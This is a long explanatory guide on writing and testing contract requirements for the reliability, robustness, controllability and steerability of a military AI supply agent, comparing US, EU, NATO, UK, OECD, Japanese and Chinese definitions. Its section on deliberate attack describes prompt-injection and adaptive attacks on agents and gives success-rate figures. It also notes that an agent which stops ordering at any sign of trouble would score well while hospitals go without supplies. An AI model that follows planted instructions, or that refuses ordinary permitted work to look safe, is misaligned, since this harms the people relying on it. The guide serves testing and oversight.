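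Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, override its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. This is very close to the memorandum's definition of controllability, but Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A clerk who approves 1,000 orders a day without reading them would be a problem under Article 14 even with a working cancel button.

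Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. The EU kept the element of time that the White House dropped, but attached it to different terms. Article 15 also treats robustness mainly as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A forged stock report could therefore count as a robustness problem under the White House definition and a cybersecurity problem under the EU's.

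The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, set these articles to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A contract should take its dates from the amended text in force when the parties sign.

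NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use closely follow the Pentagon's. Both define "governability" to include detecting unintended consequences and disengaging or deactivating a system. Under "reliability", NATO replaced the Pentagon's "effectiveness" with "robustness", to be tested within a system's defined use cases. The US memorandum extends robustness to conditions outside the intended ones. An allied test report on robustness may therefore not cover those conditions, in which case a US buyer would have to ask for more tests.

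The UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), implements the ethical principles the ministry published in 2022. One principle requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and another requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. "Demonstrably" is better for a buyer than the memorandum's "designed to be", because the supplier must then produce evidence.

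The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, are not binding, but many governments have endorsed them. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should function appropriately under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. A 2024 revision added that there should be ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves badly. The OECD therefore includes part of what the United States calls controllability under robustness.

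Japan came close to the memorandum's meaning nine years earlier. In 2017, a government-convened expert group published draft guidelines for AI developers that included a "principle of controllability". The comments on this principle cover supervision, such as monitoring and warnings, and countermeasures, such as shutting a system down, cutting it off from networks or repairing it. They also allow other trustworthy AI systems to carry out these tasks, while the White House didn't specify whether they could. The group only asked developers to "pay attention" to controllability, so the guidelines are more useful as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail standard for products.

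Chinese documents need particular care, because *kekong*, the usual word for "controllable", has two meanings in technology policy. The first is that people can control the system. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's cyber-emergency center released in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. The second meaning appears in the common phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", which describes technology that China can make and maintain without depending on foreign companies, whether or not anyone can shut it off.

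The memorandum's ban on suppliers' power to disable a system shows that the United States has a similar worry, though it doesn't call this controllability. Anyone comparing a Chinese product description with a US requirement should check whether "controllable" refers to the system's behavior or to where its parts come from.

For now, the memorandum contains the only government definition of steerability among these texts. The foreign texts don't define it, and neither do the lists of characteristics from NIST and the ISO/IEC vocabulary. The difference may come from how governments define AI. The US statute assumes human-defined objectives, while the EU and the OECD allow for "explicit or implicit" ones, which could include objectives nobody wrote down. A foreign buyer will therefore need the term spelled out.

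### One system in two jurisdictions

The table shows where each text puts the four ideas. A dash means that the text has no separate entry for the property.

| Text | Reliability | Robustness | Controllability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | No time interval | "A level", including outside intended conditions | Monitor and correct | Shape internal behavior toward given objectives |
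| NIST | Over a time interval | "Its level" | Part of "safe" | — |
| CEN draft | Includes robustness | "Under any circumstances" | Timely intervention by users or operators | — |
| Pentagon, 2020 | Safety, security and effectiveness in defined uses | — | "Governable" | — |
| DARPA | — | Against deliberate attack | Part of a wider "AI control" | Described, not defined |
| EU AI Act | Consistent performance throughout life | Resilience to errors and faults | Human oversight, with a way to stop | — |
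| NATO | Includes robustness | Part of reliability, in defined uses | "Governability" | — |
| UK defense | Demonstrable | Demonstrable | Defined means of human control | — |
| OECD | — | Includes safe function under misuse | Part of the robustness principle | — |
| Japan, 2017 | — | — | Supervision and countermeasures | — |
| China, 2025 | — | — | Preventing loss of control; elsewhere, control of supply | — |

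Suppose a supplier sells the supply agent to the Department of War and to a civilian hospital network in Europe, for a use that counts as high-risk there. If the supplier wrote a separate set of requirements from each set of definitions, the two test programs would mostly repeat each other. It takes less work to describe each behavior once, in terms a tester can check, and list beside it the rules it helps satisfy. One requirement might read, "The duty operator shall be able to stop all new orders within one minute, and the system shall then hold unsent orders for review." A single test of that requirement gives evidence for controllability under the memorandum and for the stop procedure in Article 14.

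When the two buyers require different numbers, the supplier can usually build to the stricter one. If the Americans accept up to three wrong orders in 1,000 when demand triples and the Europeans accept up to two, a version that makes no more than two satisfies both. The supplier should still report the results under each buyer's headings, because those for the forged stock report belong under cybersecurity in the European file.

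This approach does not work for the supplier's power to intervene. Article 20 of the AI Act requires a supplier that finds its high-risk system does not comply with the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A remote switch would be a convenient way to disable it. But the memorandum bans such powers, so the Department of War could not accept an agent that still had the switch, however well it did on the other tests. The supplier needs either a separate US version without the switch or a lock on the switch that only the US government can open. If there is a lock, the US contract should require a test that the supplier cannot get past it.

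## Writing and testing a reliability requirement

The memorandum's definition of reliability doesn't specify an error rate, a period or a level of confidence, so the drafter has to supply all three. The White House gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. These may help, though agencies may classify parts of them. The underlying statistics are decades old, and the supply agent is a simple example of how they work.

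### From the definition to a requirement

The drafter first decides which errors to count. Errors of very different severity need separate limits, because under a single limit of one error in 1,000, an extra carton of bandages counts the same as blood of the wrong type. The drafter takes the conditions for the requirement from the written list of intended operating conditions.

The next choice is the unit of exposure, which is what errors are counted against. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, match the unit to the system's job. Failures per hour suit a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and failures per demand suit an emergency shutdown system that acts only when called on. For flight controls, they suggest a rate per flight, because the danger is greatest at takeoff and landing. The supply agent's natural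 unit is the order, because a limit of one wrong order a day would allow an error rate of one in 200 on a day with 200 orders but only one in 2,000 on a day with 2,000.

The drafter then sets the maximum error rate and the confidence level. At 95 percent confidence, an agent whose error rate is at or above the maximum would pass the test no more than 5 percent of the time. The chance that an agent that passes is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test, so it may not be 95 percent.

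The finished requirement might read: "Under the listed conditions, fewer than one order in 1,000 shall have the wrong item, quantity or hospital before any clerk reviews it. The supplier shall demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence before delivery, every quarter, and after every change to the model, using orders the department selects at random from all 40 hospitals."

### How many clean orders are enough

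Suppose each order has the same probability *p* of being wrong, whatever happened to the others. The chance that *n* orders in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The department wants an agent at the limit to have at most a 5 percent chance of such a run, so (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*p*. The table gives the results for an agent that sends 1,000 orders a day.

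| Limit to demonstrate | Clean orders needed | Time in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 wrong in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 month |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 8 years |

This test is hard for suppliers to pass. The supply agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong in normal use, so it would fail the three-day test 95 percent of the time. An agent that made a tenth as many mistakes would still fail about one time in four. A supplier would need an agent that makes about one mistake in 58,000 orders to have a 95 percent chance of passing.

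A longer test that tolerates some errors is fairer. If the department checks 17,000 orders and accepts up to ten wrong ones, it gets the same protection against a bad agent as in the three-day test, but an agent with half the permitted error rate passes about 76 percent of the time instead of 22 percent. The parties have to fix the number of orders and the number of accepted errors in advance, because a supplier who can extend the test after each mistake gets extra chances to pass.

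### When the failure rate is not constant

Engineers often convert an error rate into the chance of getting through a period without a failure, using the formula

R(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*),

where λ is the failure rate and *t* is the length of the period. If the supply agent makes a potentially lethal error every 100 days on average, λ is 0.01 per day. The chance of avoiding such an error is 74 percent over 30 days, 37 percent over 100 days and under 3 percent over a year. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), derive this formula from the same order-by-order reasoning as above. It holds only if λ stays constant.

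That is often a poor assumption for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program whose counter returns to zero after 65,535, which makes the next output wrong. If the supply agent numbered its orders this way, it could work perfectly for 65 days and fail on the 66th. Another of their examples is a program that mishandles leap days. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before breaking on 29 February 2020. They also note that running a million copies for an hour each does not show what happens in the second hour.

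Researchers have had a similar argument about whether AI agents fail at a constant rate. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that they were between a sixth and a quarter as long. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

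Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves can't show whether the failure rate within a task is constant. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps shared by the short and long versions. Longer lists in the prompt were apparently the largest cause. A buyer therefore shouldn't measure an agent on short tasks and use the formula to predict its performance on long ones. If the supply agent prepares a hospital's 25 daily orders in one session, the test should use whole sessions.

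### Why testing alone cannot show very rare failures

Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around this, because the common bugs show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

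They also calculated that, for someone with no other information about the system, the chance that any period without a failure will be followed by another of equal length is only 50 percent. Three days without a failure by the supply agent would thus give a 50 percent chance of three more. Strong evidence from elsewhere can justify greater confidence, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence and not from the test.

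One response is to run several versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than there would be if the versions failed independently. AI models may have the same problem. Two models trained on much the same text could both read "10 boxes" as ten single items, and a vote between them would not catch the error.

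Faster testing is a better answer for some systems. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run very quickly, and the supply agent may qualify. On simulated stock reports, the department could run it 100 times faster than in normal use and finish the eight-year test in a month. The computing might also be cheap. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) paid half a cent or less per run to test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. At that price, three million runs would cost at most $15,000. But someone still has to judge the orders, which at a minute each would take one clerk about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic checker would be faster but could make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that as computing gets cheaper, the main doubts shift to the test setup and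 the way it judges answers.

Some engineers reject failure rates for software altogether. Daniels and Tudor argue that the usual models produce over-optimistic figures, and note that the aviation software standard DO-178C does not accept them. Littlewood and Strigini replied to earlier critics that anyone who prefers one certification method to another is claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, which is itself a claim about probability. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. The dispute matters less for a contract, because both camps agree that no feasible test can by itself show a failure rate of one in a billion, while a test that resembles real use can readily support a limit of one in 1,000.

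For conventional software, engineers also rely on a thorough understanding of how the design works. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider that infeasible for machine learning and recommend surrounding the AI with simpler systems that check it. For the supply agent, a short conventional program could block any order for a blood type the hospital didn't request. Engineers could examine that program line by line, which they can't do with the model.

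### Repeated success and pass^k

An AI agent may succeed at a task once and fail when it attempts the same task again. The measure *pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in a test.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task. Its pass^8, the probability that it succeeds at a task eight times in a row, is 0.9^8, or 43 percent. Another agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80 percent of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90 percent, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8)/2, or 58 percent. If the department can tell which tasks the second agent sometimes fails, it can give those tasks to clerks.

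To estimate pass^k, testers run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and divide the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies this to an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials and gets a pass^8 of 2.2 percent, which it interprets as the chance that eight users in a row are satisfied. That interpretation is too literal for a single task, because an agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would succeed eight times in a row 17 percent of the time, and one more success in the ten trials would have raised the estimate to 20 percent. The formula is correct on average, but a single estimate from so few runs can be far off, so testers need many tasks or many more runs.

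Test results suggest that a system's chance of success varies a great deal from task to task. Khanal and colleagues report that on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 61 percent of the time on one attempt and 25 percent of the time on eight in a row. If its chance had been 61 percent on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2 percent of the time. Zhao cites a similar finding from METR's data. Every run had the same outcome in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

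### What the 2026 studies measure as reliability

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success fell from 76 percent on the shortest tasks to 52 percent on the longest. Performance fell much more for some kinds of work than others. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished tasks, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The models' rankings also changed, and the one that scored highest on short tasks, at 95 percent, scored 67 percent on the longest. A supplier's average over mixed tasks is therefore a weak guide to how well a model will do the buyer's specific job.

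The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. It also introduced faults, reworded instructions and changed data formats. It used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 other airline tasks in which researchers had found errors. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Results varied between runs even though the study turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed it, so a buyer can't rely on a setting to make an agent's results repeatable.

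Two of the study's formulas show how much its definition of "reliability" differs from the memorandum's. Consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, so an agent that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. Robustness to faults is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1, so an agent that gets 40 percent of its tasks right in both cases also scores 1. The formulas are designed to separate reliability from accuracy. Under the memorandum's definition, though, an agent that sends the same wrong order every day is unreliable.

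Like the Princeton study, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) counts robustness as part of reliability, combining consistency with tolerance of rewording and faults. The official distinction still stands, since Rabanser and colleagues describe their version as a working tool for measurement, not a new definition. But a supplier could give the same overall "reliability" score of 0.8 to an agent that scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.9 for predictability and 0.6 for robustness, and to one that scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The department therefore needs the separate results, as well as the plain error rate under its listed conditions, which can't be worked out from the overall score.

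### Tests that prove less than they seem to

A test with enough orders can still use the wrong ones. Khanal and colleagues found in a trial run that some models had used up their free daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success by up to 15 percent. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warn more generally that AI systems do worse in real use than in the laboratory, because no data set covers everything that can happen. A test may also include too few rare but dangerous orders. If one order in 100 is for blood, a test of 2,995 orders includes only about 30 blood orders. Even if the system handles all 30 correctly, the department can be 95 percent confident only that it gets fewer than about one in ten blood orders wrong. The department should therefore set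 a separate test for blood orders.

Correlated errors also weaken the evidence, because the calculation assumed that each order was an independent trial. Suppose the agent reads one stock report per hospital per day, and a misreading spoils all 25 orders that follow. Three days of testing then amount to 120 trials, one for each report. If no errors occur, the test shows that the agent misreads fewer than about one report in 40. Since each misreading spoils every order in its batch, the test cannot establish a lower limit for wrong orders. Showing that fewer than one order in 1,000 is wrong would take 2,995 reports without a misreading, or 75 days of testing.

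Test evidence applies only to the version tested. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair may introduce a fault worse than the old one. If the supplier updates the model every month, the department can repeat the three-day test each time, but it can never complete the ten months of normal use needed to test for one dangerous error in 100,000. It would have to freeze the version for ten months, run the test faster on simulated reports, or rely on a separate check that doesn't change with the model.

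## Writing and testing a robustness requirement

A robustness test changes the conditions and compares the results, but the memorandum's wording gives the tester very little guidance, because almost any agent maintains "a level of performance" under "a variety of circumstances". The drafter first has to specify which changes the tester will make, the lowest acceptable performance, and whether that minimum applies to the average across the changes or to the worst result. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines two public-sector checklists for buying AI and warns that a requirement nobody can check "will not effectively provide protection".

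### Average and worst-case performance

Let *C* be the set of conditions in the requirement, *w*(*c*) the share of orders that arrive under condition *c*, and *a*(*c*) the share of those orders that the agent gets right. Average performance is the expectation

E[*a*] = Σ *w*(*c*) × *a*(*c*), summed over every *c* in *C*,

and worst-case performance is the minimum

min *a*(*c*), taken over every *c* in *C*.

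Suppose the supply agent does slightly worse than normal when communications are poor, and much worse when a hospital uses an unfamiliar form.

| Condition | Share of orders | Correct | Orders a day | Wrong orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 98% | 99.9% | 980 | 0.98 |
| Degraded communications | 1.5% | 99% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Unfamiliar forms | 0.5% | 93% | 5 | 0.35 |
| All orders | 100% | 99.85% | 1,000 | 1.48 |

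The average is 99.85 percent and the worst case is 93 percent. A supplier could truthfully report only the average, but the department would not learn that unfamiliar forms make up one order in 200 but cause nearly a quarter of the mistakes. If all five unfamiliar forms each day came from one hospital, that hospital would get a wrong order about every three days, compared with one every 40 days for a hospital in normal use.

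The average also depends on the mix of conditions. If unfamiliar forms rose to 10 percent of orders, replacing normal ones, the average would fall to 99.2 percent and the agent would make about eight mistakes a day, even though the agent had not changed. The worst case would still be 93 percent.

The worst case depends on how finely the drafter divides the conditions. Suppose half of the unfamiliar forms are handwritten, and the agent gets 88 percent of those right and 98 percent of the typed ones. Listing handwritten and typed forms as separate conditions lowers the worst case from 93 to 88 percent. If every order counted as its own condition, a single mistake would lower the worst case to zero. The contract therefore has to list the conditions.

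A worst-case guarantee covers only what is on that list. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007) shows that some worst-case designs in control engineering work only because their designers exclude cases that could happen. The danger from those cases can exceed the risk that a probabilistic design openly accepts. The table above has the same weakness because it leaves out an unfamiliar form sent over a failing network, which a hospital under fire might well send.

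*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes training image classifiers to be robust to most changes instead of all of them. It found that this balances average and worst-case performance with much less computation than training against the worst case. The approach suits a contract less well. The supply agent is at least 99 percent correct in conditions that cover 99.5 percent of its orders, so it would pass a test that ignored the remaining 0.5 percent, and those orders might all belong to the same hospital. A better requirement sets a limit for the average and a separate minimum for each listed condition.

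Each minimum needs its own sample, for the same reason that blood orders need a separate reliability test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent gets fewer than one in ten wrong, the department could test 500 unfamiliar forms and accept up to 38 mistakes. The supply agent would pass this test about 73 percent of the time. Five such forms arrive each day, so waiting for 500 would take 100 days, and the tester will usually have to collect or create them instead.

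### Natural change

Researchers call it *distribution shift* when the inputs a system receives in use come to differ from its training data. This can happen without anyone intending harm, for example when a hospital adopts a new form or a newly arrived unit uses different abbreviations.

Testers usually look for this problem with data from a source the developers did not use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained on German road signs and also tested on Belgian and Chinese ones. The network recognized 96 percent of the German signs, 88 percent of the Belgian and 82 percent of the Chinese, even though the test left out any type of sign that was not in the German set.

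Changes in paperwork can cause larger drops in accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports how models that read bank checks performed on Indian-style checks with different bank names and date formats. One model's accuracy fell from 98 percent on familiar checks to 59 percent on the new ones, while another's fell from 91 to 79 percent. Two very small models dropped from 85 and 73 percent to almost zero. A department that chose between the first two models by their accuracy on familiar checks would have picked the one that did worse on the new ones.

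*Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for such failures. A model has to find and identify each part of a page before it can read the contents, and if it gets the layout wrong, it may skip text or repeat itself. If the supply agent skips a line, a hospital could receive its order without the anaesthetic. The tester should therefore check for missing items as well as wrong ones.

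Shen and colleagues recommend testing on several independent outside data sets with enough hard cases, and reporting results separately for inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that do not. The department could collect forms from allied hospitals and keep them from the supplier until the test. The results would still cover only the kinds of change that the department thought to include. Shen and colleagues also describe telling relevant shifts from irrelevant ones as an unsolved problem. A new letterhead should make no difference to the supply agent, but a switch from counting single items to counting boxes could multiply every order.

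### Faults and lost inputs

Engineers test how a system handles faults by causing them deliberately, a practice called *fault injection*. *ReliabilityBench* describes how Netflix did this to its live services with a set of tools called the Simian Army. Tests of AI agents often omit fault injection. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), the usual benchmarks assume that an agent's tools, such as databases, respond correctly and on time. After adding wrong content, delays and badly structured replies, the researchers concluded that a larger model does not by itself tolerate faults better.

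*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a test design that a buyer could copy. It uses seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, partial replies and out-of-date information, and varies the chance of a fault from 0 to 50 percent. It fixes the random choices in advance so that every system compared meets the same faults. The chance applies to each step, not to each task. If the supply agent looks up five things for every order and each lookup has a 10 percent chance of a fault, about 41 percent of orders will have at least one. A requirement that mentions "a 10 percent fault rate" therefore has to specify whether the rate is per step or per task.

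It also matters whether the agent receives any sign of the fault. Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with a 20 percent chance of a fault, but the researchers caution that their changes covered only part of what agents meet in practice. An agent can retry after an error message, but it gets no warning if the stock database reports 400 units of blood at a hospital that has 40. The *Self-Healing* design tests such silent faults separately, by replacing a correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The supply agent's contract should also set a separate limit for silent faults, because an agent could pass the test for visible faults just by retrying.

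"Degraded communications" likewise covers several faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, notes that network engineers have tools that imitate lost, delayed, duplicated and corrupted messages. If the warehouse's confirmation is lost, the supply agent may send the order again and the hospital may receive two shipments. If a stock report is delayed, the agent may reorder supplies that arrived yesterday. The agent could handle one of these faults perfectly and the other badly and still average 99 percent.

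Fault tests are easier to interpret than tests of natural change, because the tester caused the fault, can repeat it and knows what the right order was. But they cannot show how often each fault will happen in the field, so the department has to estimate that from its network records before it can calculate an average.

### Deliberate attack

The White House did not mention an adversary in its definition of robustness. It defined AI security separately and mentioned "adversarial attacks" only in its definition of AI incident response. A supplier could therefore argue that a forged stock report is a security matter and falls outside the robustness requirement. By contrast, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes robustness testing as covering unexpected events "whether technical or targeted".

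The drafter can settle the question by describing the adversary in the requirement. The description should cover what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, and how many attempts the attacker gets. For the supply agent, it might be someone who can send stock reports from one hospital's account, cannot change the central database, and makes up to 1,000 attempts. (Resistance to being retrained is a separate matter and needs its own requirement.)

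An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. DARPA warns that an attacker using AI could make thousands of attempts per second, so limiting how many reports one account can send may help more than a small improvement in the model.

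Average performance is a poor guide to performance under attack, because the attacker chooses the conditions. Suppose the agent misreads one form in 10,000. It would receive such a form by chance about once every ten days. An attacker who discovered what made the agent misread that form could send one every hour.

For the same reason, tests that use a fixed collection of attacks overstate robustness. The supplier can adjust its defenses until they block every attack in the collection, but a real attacker who gets blocked will try something else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the difference for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. On one small open model, the most successful fixed attack on each defense worked 21.7 percent of the time on average, and the figure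 rose to 41.8 percent when attacks could adapt to the defense. Some of the defenses that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Both models are much smaller than the ones a defense department would probably buy, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but attackers who adapt will still have an advantage.

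The requirement should therefore give testers access to the finished system, including its defenses, and let them revise their attacks after seeing the results. It should also cover more than the attackers' success rate, because an agent that stopped ordering at the first sign of a problem would score very well on that measure while the hospitals ran out of supplies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, AgentDojo, that reports three figures: how well the agent does its job without an attack, how well it does its job during one, and how often the attacker achieves a specific goal.

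Even good testers can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as what they found. If they can make the agent send wrong orders 5 percent of the time, the department knows that the agent's worst-case performance is no better than 95 percent. If they find no failures, a more skilled team might still find some.

### What formal verification can prove

A mathematical proof can rule out every change in a given set, including changes that no attacker has tried yet. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose second part (24029-2) covers such proofs, distinguishes them from statistical tests, which can demonstrate robustness but not prove it. Engineers first describe the network as a mathematical function, then express the requirement as a formula, and finally run a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.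 For a network *f* that labels an image *x* correctly, a typical requirement is

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x′* in which no pixel value differs from *x* by more than ε.

The most successful programs in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe start with the range of values each pixel could take. They then calculate, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain the network's intermediate results. If the correct label's score is higher than every other label's throughout the final ranges, the program has a proof. If the ranges overlap, the correct label may still always score highest, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. The program then splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries each one until it finishes or runs out of time.

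The number of pieces can grow very quickly, which is one reason the proofs cover small changes. One set of problems in the competition used vision models with two or three layers and let each color value change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Another allowed camera movements of a hundredth of a millimeter. Robustness is harder to prove for larger changes. When researchers trained a network to withstand changes of 2/255, it labeled 84 percent of test images correctly, and a leading program could prove robustness for 66 percent. For changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 percent.

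Most of these proofs are also *local*, meaning each applies to a single starting input. A proof that the supply agent reads one scanned form correctly despite slight smudging does not cover another form, let alone a new layout. A *global* proof covers every input in a domain, but ISO/IEC notes that global properties are harder to specify, especially when individual inputs have no meaning of their own, as with pixels.

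Language adds another difficulty, because the number of possible sentences is infinite and a proof needs a precisely bounded set. In one competition problem, a model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and a tiny network used those numbers to sort the sentences. Researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew a box around the resulting numbers, and asked for a proof that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A rewording they had not generated could fall outside the box, so a supplier that advertised the network as "proven robust to rewording" would be overstating the result. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most defenses for these models have no provable guarantees and that the main proof methods work only on small networks so far. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models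 with billions of parameters.

A buyer can still use proofs for small components. Aircraft collision avoidance is a common example because its inputs are quantities that engineers understand, and the networks in the competition's version have only five inputs and 300 artificial neurons each. The supply agent could have a similarly small network that flags suspicious orders from a few numbers, such as the quantity ordered, the stock on hand and the hospital's usual consumption. The department could then require a proof that the network flags every order for more than ten times the usual amount. The department should also ask for a second program to confirm the proof, since eight of the competition's 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample.

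### Credit for stopping

Outside its listed conditions, the supply agent can stop and ask a clerk instead of risking a wrong order. Engineers call this kind of controlled decline *graceful degradation*, as opposed to sudden failure, and Rabanser and colleagues treat it as the core of robustness in fields such as aviation.

The memorandum's definition does not count this in the agent's favor, as with the tenfold rise in demand described earlier. If the agent passes all five of a day's unfamiliar forms to a clerk, the clerk spends about five minutes on them and probably makes fewer mistakes than the agent would. But on a literal reading of the definition, the agent's performance on those forms has fallen from 93 percent to zero.

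The contract can fix this by counting correct orders, wrong orders and handovers separately. It needs to limit handovers as well as mistakes, because an agent that handed over everything would never send a wrong order but would be useless. The requirement might read: "On forms outside the approved list, the agent shall send a wrong order for fewer than one form in 100, and may instead pass any form to the duty clerk within two minutes of receiving it. On approved forms, it shall pass fewer than one order in 200 to the clerk."

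To meet this requirement, the system has to detect unfamiliar forms, and the model's own confidence may be a poor guide. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether models reported higher confidence on the tasks they completed correctly than on those they got wrong. Recent models have generally become better at distinguishing the two in customer-service tasks, but not in general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest did worse than earlier ones. A conventional program that compares each form's layout with the approved list would be easier to test.

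Stopping can also be dangerous. If a hospital urgently needs blood and no clerk is on duty, an order that waits until morning may do more harm than one with the wrong quantity. The drafter has to decide what happens in that case. For example, the agent could repeat the hospital's last approved blood order and alert the duty officer. Attackers may also try to trigger handovers. A thousand forged forms would overwhelm a single clerk, so the testers should check whether genuine orders still get through during such an attack.

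## Writing and testing a steerability requirement

A steerability test changes the agent's objective and checks whether its orders change to match. The drafter has to specify how closely the orders must match the new objective and what must stay the same, and researchers have a good way to measure both. The memorandum's phrase "shape the internal behavior" is harder to turn into a test. It could refer to at least three engineering methods, and all three can succeed without the buyer learning what objectives the agent picked up in training.

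### From style requests to "internal behavior"

AI researchers often use "steerability" in a modest sense. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model's ability to satisfy a wide range of specific user goals, and tests it by asking models to make a text more formal or easier to read. One earlier study it cites is about steering models toward personas. AI companies use the word too. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, says the company works to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". Two of those adjectives also appear in the memorandum, which grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but no source shows that the drafters borrowed them from the company.

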